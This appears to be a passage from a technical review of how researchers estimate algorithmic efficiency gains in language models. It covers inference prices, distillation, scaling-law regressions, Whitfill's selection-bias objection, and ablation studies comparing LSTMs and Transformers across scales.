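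The price of a completed task is more relevant to efficiency than the price of a token, but Zhu reaches no conclusion about it because his estimates range from a fall to a rise and every interval includes zero. He has withdrawn a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper. The main problem is that his token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to all earlier months. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so he cannot use them to test the 13-fold figure.

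### Does distillation explain the fall?

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts the threefold annual gain in inference efficiency and proposes that distillation is the main cause. As the largest models improve, developers distil them into better small models, which reach scores that once required larger models. On this view, the falling price of reaching a given score is weak evidence that training methods have become more efficient.

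A commenter objected that distillation can lower costs only once. The first distilled models are much better than other models of their size, but after that the small models improve only as fast as the large ones. For example, Google's small Flash models should improve about as much from one generation to the next as its large Pro models do.

Byrnes replied that a better teacher could let a smaller student model reach the same score. For example, a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer, better teacher might match a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from an older one. The smaller model would cost 60% less per token to run, and the next generation of teachers could repeat the gain. The commenter accepted this for students of a fixed size, but suggested that training on a teacher's written-out reasoning might count as algorithmic progress rather than better data.

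Byrnes's reply answers the objection that the gain happens only once, but it also implies that the gain depends on teacher models continuing to improve. If they stopped improving, a fixed distillation method would soon stop lowering the price of a given score. Teachers improve partly because developers use more compute to train them, so some of the fall in inference prices may result from higher training compute.

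It is not known how much of the fall distillation explains. Byrnes, who describes himself as far from an expert on the subject, does not measure it. Zhu's data offer some indirect support for distillation as an explanation, because small versions of larger models caused much of the fall in his index. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini account for nearly all of the drop in May 2025, and GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini for over half of the drop in September. But the largest contributor in February was DeepSeek-R1, a full-size reasoning model, and Zhu did not study how developers trained any of these models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts designs may also explain why prices fell fastest for high scores.

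The answer affects forecasts that use prices to measure efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives half the weight in its efficiency estimate to Gundlach and colleagues' 3.2-fold figure for GPQA Diamond, and a sixth to each of three other measures. It treats the similar rates for inference and pre-training as two measures of efficiency that agree. Byrnes warns against this reading because similar rates can have different causes. If distillation drives the price trend, inference could keep getting cheaper as long as developers build better teacher models, even if the compute needed to train them to a given level stopped falling.

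## Estimating efficiency trends from published language models

Prices reflect the cost of running a model, not the cost of training it. Repeating the AlexNet count for language models would measure training efficiency directly, but retraining dozens of old and new designs becomes very expensive as models grow. Most analysts instead estimate how fast efficiency grew from the scores, release dates and training compute of models that developers trained for their own purposes.

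There are two main ways to estimate efficiency trends from published language models. An analyst can pick a level of performance, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through those models over time. Or the analyst can fit one formula with a time term to all the models, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image classifiers.

### A scaling law with a time term

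*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) draws on test results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The tests were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which use Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank, which uses news text. Researchers had reported results on them for years, so old and new models had scores on the same tests.

They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and let both penalties shrink over time:

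L = E + (A/N^a) × e^(−p(Y − Y0)) + (B/D^b) × e^(−q(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication and Y0 is a reference year. The new constants, p and q, set how fast the parameter penalty and the data penalty fall for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. Each year of progress multiplies the data penalty by e^(−q), while using m times as much data multiplies it by m^(−b). A year of progress therefore has the same effect on the data penalty as using e^(q/b) times as much data, and the same effect on the parameter penalty as using e^(p/a) times as many parameters. Since compute is about 6ND, the yearly gain in compute is the product of these two factors.

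In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimate q at 0.038 and b at 0.030, so a year of progress helped about as much as having 3.5 times the data. Their estimate of p is almost zero, which would mean that nearly all the progress came from better use of data. That split is unreliable because a higher estimate of p goes with a lower estimate of q, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate of their combined effect is more reliable.

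This formula gives a halving time of 6.1 months for the compute needed to reach a given loss. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants, and combining results across the different forms of the formula gives 7.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 22.5. The compute needed might therefore have fallen by less than half each year, or by more than a hundredfold. The first version of the paper gave an interval of 5 to 14 months. The interval widened after they corrected their data and included more of the uncertainty about which formula is right.

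They also tried the first method on two earlier models. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match the later ALiBi halved every 16.6 months. Both rates are slower than the main estimate but within its interval. Each is based on a handful of models.

If the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023, efficiency improved 22,000-fold. The compute used in large training runs grew about a million-fold over the same years, so by this estimate added compute contributed more than better methods. But the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues never saw a gain of even 10,000-fold between two models in their data. They also warn that some improvements may do little for small models. Gundlach and colleagues later measured a total gain of only about eightfold at very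 small scale.

### Estimating the effect of compute separately

Developers adopted better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, which makes it hard for any regression to tell the two apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this by first estimating the effect of compute from models that share the same methods. It places 179 models on a single capability scale, an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumes that

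C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b now stands for the quality of its methods and data. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same recipe, so within a generation b is constant and any difference in capability comes from compute. Three generations give an average k of 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With k known, the formula gives b for every other model.

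Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On these figures, developers who had kept their compute constant would still have made a little over half of that progress.

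The sixfold figure depends heavily on k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds. Llama 3.1 gives a much lower k than the two earlier generations, and a lower k means that better methods must account for more of the improvement. The paper does not explain why Llama 3.1 differs. Other reasonable choices change the estimate just as much.

| How the rate was estimated | Annual fall in compute needed | Range or 95% interval |
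|---|---|---|
| Average k from three Llama generations | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| k from Llama 1 only | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| k from Llama 2 only | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| k from Llama 3.1 only | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Cheapest models within narrow bands of capability | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

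The estimate in the fifth row is probably too low. Models with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods, so a line drawn through all the models makes compute look more effective than it is and leaves less improvement to attribute to methods.

The last row uses the first method and shows how badly it can go wrong with few data points. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly saving to a year gives an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

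### Catching up with recent models

The highest of the recent estimates also comes from the first method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, combines Epoch AI's compute figures with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with record-low compute.

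The median rate across scores was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Individual rates ranged from 2-fold a year for a score of 50 to 30,000-fold for a score of 45. Without the 30,000-fold result, the same weights give an average of about 25-fold.

The line for a score of 45 begins with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less. Scher accepts that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week. A critic in the comments argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, both widely seen as inefficient, accounted for his results. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew that objection.

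As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it on benchmarks and took about a tenth of the compute to train, which works out to a gain in training efficiency of about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, and it generates so many more tokens that it costs more to use. Some of the compute saved in training may have shifted to inference. Scher picked the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time, so they are not a random sample.

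Taking other evidence into account, Scher expects the compute needed to match an existing model to fall about 20-fold in a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. He and his critic disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Scher predicted that matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would take 20 times less compute by September 2026, and the critic's forecast works out to about 13 times less. The critic thought even the smaller figure would overstate real catch-up progress, because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks.

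### Why catching up can be faster than moving ahead

Scher's figure describes how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with little compute. Forecasters also want to know how much the best possible model improves when the training budget stays the same. The formula C = k × log F + b connects the two, but the compute saved by a given gain in capability depends on k. When k is smaller, extra compute adds less capability, so a better method saves more compute in matching an old score. Suppose better methods add 0.3 units of capability at a fixed budget. If k is 0.20, this improvement cuts the compute needed for the old capability by a factor of 4.5. If k is 0.12, it cuts it by a factor of 12.

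With distillation, one of the two rates can be high while the other is zero. Suppose the best existing model took 10^25 operations to train, and a developer uses its outputs to train an equally capable model with 10^24. The compute needed to catch up has fallen tenfold, counting only the final training run. But progress at a fixed budget is zero, because nobody can yet build a better model with 10^25 operations when no stronger teacher exists.

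Later developers also have the advantage of knowing that a capability is possible, and they may know how to achieve it. The first developer may also have used far more compute than necessary in order to finish early, as the Grok 3 example suggests. Estimates of catch-up are therefore most useful for judging how fast capabilities spread, and are a poor guide to how fast the frontier would advance if developers stopped increasing their compute.

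### Whitfill's objection

All of these estimates treat each model's compute as given. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. If the quality of a developer's methods affects that choice, a regression will attribute some of the effect of methods to compute, or the reverse.

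Ho and colleagues' formula makes efficiency depend only on the date, so every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill adds a term, ε, for how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average for that year. To keep the algebra short, he considers only the data penalty and sets E to zero. The loss then follows

ln L = ln B − b × ln D − b × g × (Y − Y0) − b × ε

where g is the true annual rate of progress. Analysts can observe L, D and Y but not ε, so they fit the formula without its last term. The direction of the resulting error depends on the covariance of ln D and ε, that is, on whether developers with better methods use more data or less:

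sign of the error in g = −sign of Cov(ln D, ε)

If developers with better methods also use more data, their models do well for both reasons, but the regression attributes all of the advantage to data. It therefore overestimates b and underestimates the rate of progress, which is the effect of time divided by b. If developers with better methods use less data, the regression underestimates b and overestimates progress.

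Whitfill thinks better training methods could go with either larger or smaller datasets. A company that is good at handling large datasets is probably good at designing training methods too. But a company with better methods may already have the best product with a modest amount of data, and so have no reason to pay for more. His proof assumes that b and g are positive, that datasets have grown over time, and that any negative relationship between data and methods is not too strong.

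The size of the error is

error in g = −(g + s) × c/(V + c)

where c is the covariance of ln D and ε, s is the annual growth rate of training data and V is the variation in ln D that remains after removing its trend over time. Fast growth in data makes the error larger. Because c also appears in the denominator, a negative c produces a larger error than a positive c of the same size.

Whitfill's simulation shows this asymmetry. He kept the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data and generated artificial losses with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression gave an average of 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on how widely he assumed methods vary between developers.

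He also looks for signs of the bias in real estimates. Experiments that hold methods fixed, such as the runs behind Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, give a b of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. If the smaller value is wrong and everything else is right, Ho and colleagues' rate of progress is about nine times too high. The halving time would then be six years instead of eight months, and the yearly gain in compute efficiency would be about 12% instead of almost threefold.

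Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two values could differ for many reasons other than selection. His equations imply that selection cannot explain the whole gap. Selection strong enough to shrink b from 0.37 to 0.04 would also greatly inflate the estimated effect of time. Correcting Ho and colleagues' estimates for that much selection would imply that efficiency got worse over the years if training data grew by more than about 12% a year, and the data grew much faster than that.

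Another explanation is that the two exponents measure different things. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent describes how fast the data penalty shrinks once the unavoidable loss, E, is subtracted. Ho and colleagues mostly left E out of their formula, so their terms must account for the entire loss, which falls much more slowly. Under the corrected scaling law, doubling Chinchilla's training data would reduce its entire loss at a rate equivalent to an exponent of about 0.01. The same calculation gives about 0.09 for a model with 50 million parameters and a billion training tokens. A value of 0.04 lies between these figures, so it can arise without any selection. If this explanation is right, dividing Ho and colleagues' time effect by 0.37 mixes two incompatible formulas.

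Ho and colleagues doubt that leaving out E is the cause, because they got similar exponents when they included it, although they also say their data are too poor to estimate E well. They think the main reason is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where high and low exponents are hard to tell apart.

The ninefold figure is therefore weak evidence, but nobody yet knows the sign of the covariance, and Whitfill argues that the same problem affects almost all estimates based on published models. He suggests running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or finding events that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their methods. The Rosetta Stone approach avoids part of the problem because it estimates the effect of compute within model families that share a recipe, but that estimate uses only 12 models from one company.

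In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone paper, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 estimate. The error bars in the studies he reviews run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, counting all training compute, including post-training. He adds that this guess might change from day to day.

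Ho still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because different approaches point to similar rates. But the approaches rely on the same kind of data, which makes their agreement less reassuring. According to Ho's review, Whitfill and two co-authors estimated in a later paper that efficiency improves threefold a year, with an interval from twofold to 40-fold.

### How developers' aims enter the data

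Developers built the models in these datasets for different purposes, which affects how much compute each model appears to need. Overtrained models used more training compute than their scores required. Ho and colleagues' formula has separate terms for parameters and data, so it can allow for an unusual mix. The Rosetta Stone formula contains only total compute, so the same model looks as if its developer used worse methods. Fitting a line through the models that used the least compute for their scores excludes most overtrained ones, but it also selects models whose compute was underestimated. Scher found that errors in two models' compute figures had pushed an early version of his estimate to 200-fold.

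Choosing training data that resembles the test has the opposite effect. About 98% of the models in Ho and colleagues' dataset had trained on the benchmark's own training text. Early researchers often used nothing else, while later ones used large collections of web text that may not have included Wikipedia. In one reconstruction of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text, without increasing the total amount of data, cut perplexity (e^L, so lower is better) on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change in the data lowered it by as much as almost four years of progress would.

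OpenAI left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training data, so GPT-2 looks less efficient on this test than it was, and later models that trained on Wikipedia appear to have made more progress than they did. Ho and colleagues checked whether such differences were driving their result by fitting the formula only to the roughly 85% of models that had trained on the benchmark's training text but not on its test text. The halving time was 5.7 months, close to the original 6.1. This suggests that the mixture of training sets did not create the trend, though the check does not account for differences in the other text used to train the models.

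Better data may account for much of the measured efficiency gain in recent models. Ho's review points out that progress of 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though their designs are fairly similar. He finds it more plausible that much of the gain comes from data. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add large amounts of synthetic data, which other models generate for the tasks developers want a model to do well. Some of this makes a model better at many things, which is a real efficiency gain, but some of it raises benchmark scores without making the model more useful, and a regression can't distinguish the two.

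The choice of benchmarks can have this effect even if no developer is trying to inflate its scores. The index Scher used gives a lot of weight to tasks where a model uses software tools over many steps. Developers in 2023 hardly trained for such tasks, so their models score badly on them, and a newer model can match those scores with very little compute. Scher accepts that this favours recent models, but thinks it suits the question of how little compute developers need to reproduce the skills that matter today.

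*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a test for tuning of this kind. It compares capability estimates from 9 recent benchmarks on which leading developers had publicly reported results with estimates from 10 on which they had not. The estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the paper's average k, 0.12 units equals about a doubling of training compute. If the effect of tuning had grown by that much over two years, a true rate of 4.2-fold a year would look like 6-fold. The test would not detect tuning that affects both groups of benchmarks, such as training on large numbers of exam-style questions.

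To support its case for fast progress, the review compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU's exam questions. Epoch AI converts the difference in scores into compute using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. This gives an efficiency gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, or about 30-fold to 3,000-fold over five years.

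The two models used equal compute, which makes the comparison unusually clean, but OpenAI built them for different purposes. MMLU came out a few months after GPT-3, so OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3 with it in mind. By 2025 MMLU had been a standard test for years, and any training data chosen to improve exam performance would make the measured gain larger. One commenter on Scher's post suggested that OpenAI might have distilled gpt-oss-20b from a larger model, which would also increase the gain.

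Model size, by contrast, biases the estimated gain downward. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended. Using the same compute to train a model with about 20 billion parameters gives at least 130 tokens per parameter. OpenAI could probably have reached the same MMLU score with less training compute if it had accepted a larger model that cost more to run. The conversion from scores to compute may also understate the gain. OpenAI's later models had better methods as well as more compute, so the extra compute looks more effective than it was. The same bias lowers the Rosetta Stone estimate to 2.7-fold when k comes from all models.

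## How target level and scale change the measured gain

Whitfill's objection does not apply when the same researchers train models with both the old and new methods and choose the compute themselves. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models on the same web text and compared how much compute each method needed to reach a given loss. How the methods compared depended heavily on which loss they chose.

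### Removing one improvement at a time

In an ablation experiment, Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They set the target at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version of the model could reach. A model with this loss is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

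| Newer component | Older component | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse square-root schedule | Under 1.05 |
| SwiGLU activation (a function applied to signals inside the network) | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |

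None of these changes halved the compute, and their savings overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with the older version of every component except the optimiser. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern when they included the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which many language models used before the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. The researchers think components from the same era work better together, much as a modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than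 a Model T, and that swapping one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributes.

The size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted to many runs, while individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9. One likely reason is that the lines were fitted only to results from 10^16 operations upwards. The Transformer's line reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10^15 operations, which is an extrapolation below that range.

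Gundlach and colleagues could not get close to 22,000, even with generous allowances for inventions they did not test. They took estimates from other papers of 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokenisers. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76.

### The gap between LSTMs and Transformers

To test whether the gains grow with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and used 40 tokens per parameter so that no run stopped before its most efficient point. They then subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the lowest loss any model can reach, from each loss and fitted a power law to each design's best results.

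The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the easy target, a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a harder target, a loss of 4.4. If the Transformer were the only progress between 2012 and 2023, an analyst using the easy target would report that efficiency doubled every 44 months, and one using the harder target would report that it doubled every 27 months.

The 29-fold figure already involves some extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM took about 10^17 operations to train, but on the fitted line an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 to reach a loss of 4.4. At 10^17 operations, the line gives a loss of about 4.8, where the Transformer's advantage is about 13-fold. The advantage therefore grows within the range of the experiments, though over a narrower span than the two headline figures suggest.

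### The gain as a function of compute

A short derivation shows why the target matters. Suppose that the old method's loss above the floor is a × C^(−p) after C operations, and the new method's is b × C^(−q). Let G be the compute-equivalent gain, so that the new method matches the old one with C/G operations:

a × C^(−p) = b × (C/G)^(−q)

Solving for G gives

G = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale, as most estimates of efficiency trends assume. If q is larger than p, the new method improves faster with compute, so the gain keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a = 39.7 and p = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and q = 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes the gain 1.9 times larger.

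The same equations give the gain at a chosen target loss. If the target is x above the floor, the gain is proportional to x^(−(1/p − 1/q)), which is x^(−4.2) with these exponents. Lowering the target from 5.3 to 4.4 lowers x from 3.4 to 2.5, which should multiply the gain by 3.6. The reported gain rises from 7.9 to 29, a factor of 3.7.

This formula takes the old method's result as the target. Davidson and colleagues' version of the gain takes the new result instead. With C now standing for the new method's compute, it is

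(a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

Measuring the gain at the new method's result always gives the larger figure when the gain grows with scale, because that result is a harder target. For the Retro Transformer, the fits give b = 74.9 and q = 0.089. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, matching the LSTM's result would take about 230 times less compute with the Transformer. Matching the Transformer's result would take about 1,400 times more compute with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues' totals for 2023 fit only the second calculation. A count that starts from an old result, like the one for AlexNet, would give the smaller gain.

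### The gain from dividing compute better

The other improvement whose benefit grew with scale was Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law was correct and that developers had previously followed Kaplan and colleagues, whose advice works out to

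N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

For each budget, they put this N and D into the scaling law to get a loss, then found the least compute that reaches the same loss with the best mix of N and D. Their formula gives the following gains.

| Compute with the old advice (operations) | Gain from the new advice |
|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.5 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
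| 10^24 | 18 |

The old advice was almost perfect at around 10^19 operations and became steadily worse at larger budgets. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, following it means training a model with 50 billion parameters on only 43 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter.

The 3.7 figure is probably too high. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it with Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, and Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants lower it to about 2.3. Developers also may not have followed the old advice so closely. For GPT-3's compute budget, that advice calls for about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens. By the original constants, GPT-3's actual mix took about 3 times as much compute as necessary, while the recommended mix would have taken 11 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge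 that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers used.

### Where the 3,360-fold total comes from

Extending the fitted lines to the 2023 budget gives a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues measure each one's share of the total by its logarithm, so a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a 10-fold gain.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale |
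|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Small changes to the Transformer, and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two rows make up the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent improvements. An error in the 3.7 would only change how the gain is split between these two rows, because the researchers measured well-proportioned Transformers and then divided out the allocation gain.

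A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.1-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' total is 6.5 times larger, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers, untested inventions or errors in the exponents could explain the difference.

The figure in the last row may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat the small changes as equally useful at every scale, but their fitted exponents for the modern and Retro Transformers differ slightly (0.093 and 0.089). If that difference is real, the gain from the small changes would roughly double as scale increases from 10^15 to 10^22 operations.

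Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2-fold gain, but *Notes* cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that estimates 20-fold at 10^20. A larger benefit that grows with compute would raise the total gain and make even more of it depend on scale.

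### One history, two rates of progress

When the gain grows with compute, efficiency can appear to improve every year without new inventions. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and increase only its compute, at the historical rate of 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2-fold, if the benefit of mixture-of-experts is constant. Working back from 3,360 in 2023 gives these figures.

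| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 180 | 2 |
| 2020 | 780 | 2 |
| 2023 | 3,360 | 2 |

Efficiency doubles every 17 months when measured against the LSTM, but does not improve when measured against the ordinary Transformer. Both results are correct, but the first describes savings over a method that developers had already abandoned. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as training budgets grew, and a trend line makes that growth look like steady progress.

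It is less clear whether this explains Ho and colleagues' result. A commenter on Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that Ho and colleagues' data include many models from after 2018, trained at different times with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should show no progress in that period. But compute rose over time, as the commenter also noted, and Ho and colleagues' main formula uses the same exponents for every design. The formula can therefore count a benefit of running Transformers at larger scale as progress over time.

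### How far the extrapolation reaches

In Epoch AI's 2026 review *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that Gundlach and colleagues infer gains at compute budgets about five orders of magnitude larger than those in their experiments. The relationship between gain and scale might change at larger scales, and Ho says that experiments with more compute are needed to find out whether it does.

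An LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10^25 operations to match the 2023 Transformer, over 1,000 times the Transformer's compute. The largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10^17 operations, so this estimate assumes that a line fitted to results spanning about one order of magnitude holds for eight more.

A small error in slope becomes a large error over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. When they changed the exponent without fixing the loss anywhere in the experimental range, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but that test also changes the losses they had measured. In both tests, the Transformer and the better allocation still accounted for most of the gain.

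The published 95% confidence intervals, at most 0.001 either side of each exponent, cover only how well the lines fit the points. Hoffmann and colleagues' data give an exponent of 0.154 for Transformers, which differs from 0.093 by more than twice the gap between Transformers and LSTMs. Different text and tokenisers may explain the difference, and Porian and colleagues' exponents, 0.092 to 0.106, are much closer to 0.093. Tuning could also shift the exponents by more than the intervals suggest. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM's line steeper. Gundlach and colleagues did check one alternative, an LSTM with two layers, and it did worse at every size.

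The total gain has also changed between versions of the paper. Early commentary, including Ho's review, quotes a gain of over 20,000-fold at about 10^23 operations, but extending the current result to that budget gives roughly 7,000-fold.

The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier study of speech models that also found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs. They estimate the Transformer's advantage at 2017 budgets as 77-fold, close to the 60-fold that Ho and colleagues attribute to it. But scale dependence cannot explain all progress. Ho points out that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute.

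### Tests at other scales

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. It estimates that the Transformer gave a 20-fold to 50-fold compute gain, based on figures in the paper that introduced the architecture. Those figures compare the Transformer with the best rival translation systems rather than with a matched LSTM. The rival used for the 50-fold figure also combined several separately trained models, which raised its compute.

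They then trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured each compute-equivalent gain at the baseline's final loss, counting steps instead of operations.

| Change | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus Flash Attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
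| Multi-query attention (saves memory by sharing parts of the attention calculation) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks back at only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues read this as support for their two categories, but the supposedly compute-independent changes lost much of their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size, although two sizes are too few to show a trend. In the smaller model, multiplying the separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.65, close to the measured 3.48. Gundlach and colleagues' gains did not multiply this closely.

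The figures for the two attention changes contain an error. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42 and the baseline 3.54, so sparse attention must have matched the baseline's loss within the same 50,000 steps. By the paper's definition, its gain therefore cannot be below 1. The same is true of multi-query attention. Correcting this would strengthen the case that both changes help more at larger scale.

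Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effect of training methods from the effect of data. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer recipes cut the compute needed 3.7-fold, and newer data cut it 12-fold.

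Here too the savings overlapped. Multiplying them predicts a 44-fold gain, but using the newest recipe and data together gave about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that filtering data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. They also argue that many new methods mainly helped by making large training runs possible. A method that keeps a very large run from failing may save nothing in a small one.

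The effect of scale on measured gains influences which ideas researchers pursue. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson's (2025) summary of his work with Sanderson, argues that developers with large budgets have an advantage because the most valuable methods can look useless in small tests. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips.

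### Byrnes's estimate for core training methods

Byrnes used Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate progress since 2018 in what he calls the core learning algorithm, which includes network designs and optimisers. He thinks these methods, apart from the Transformer and the corrected allocation of compute, have probably improved efficiency less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. He allows 2- to 3-fold for mixture-of-experts, under 1.5-fold for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and about 2-fold for others they left out. He counts better data, techniques for handling long texts and hardware-specific speed-ups separately.

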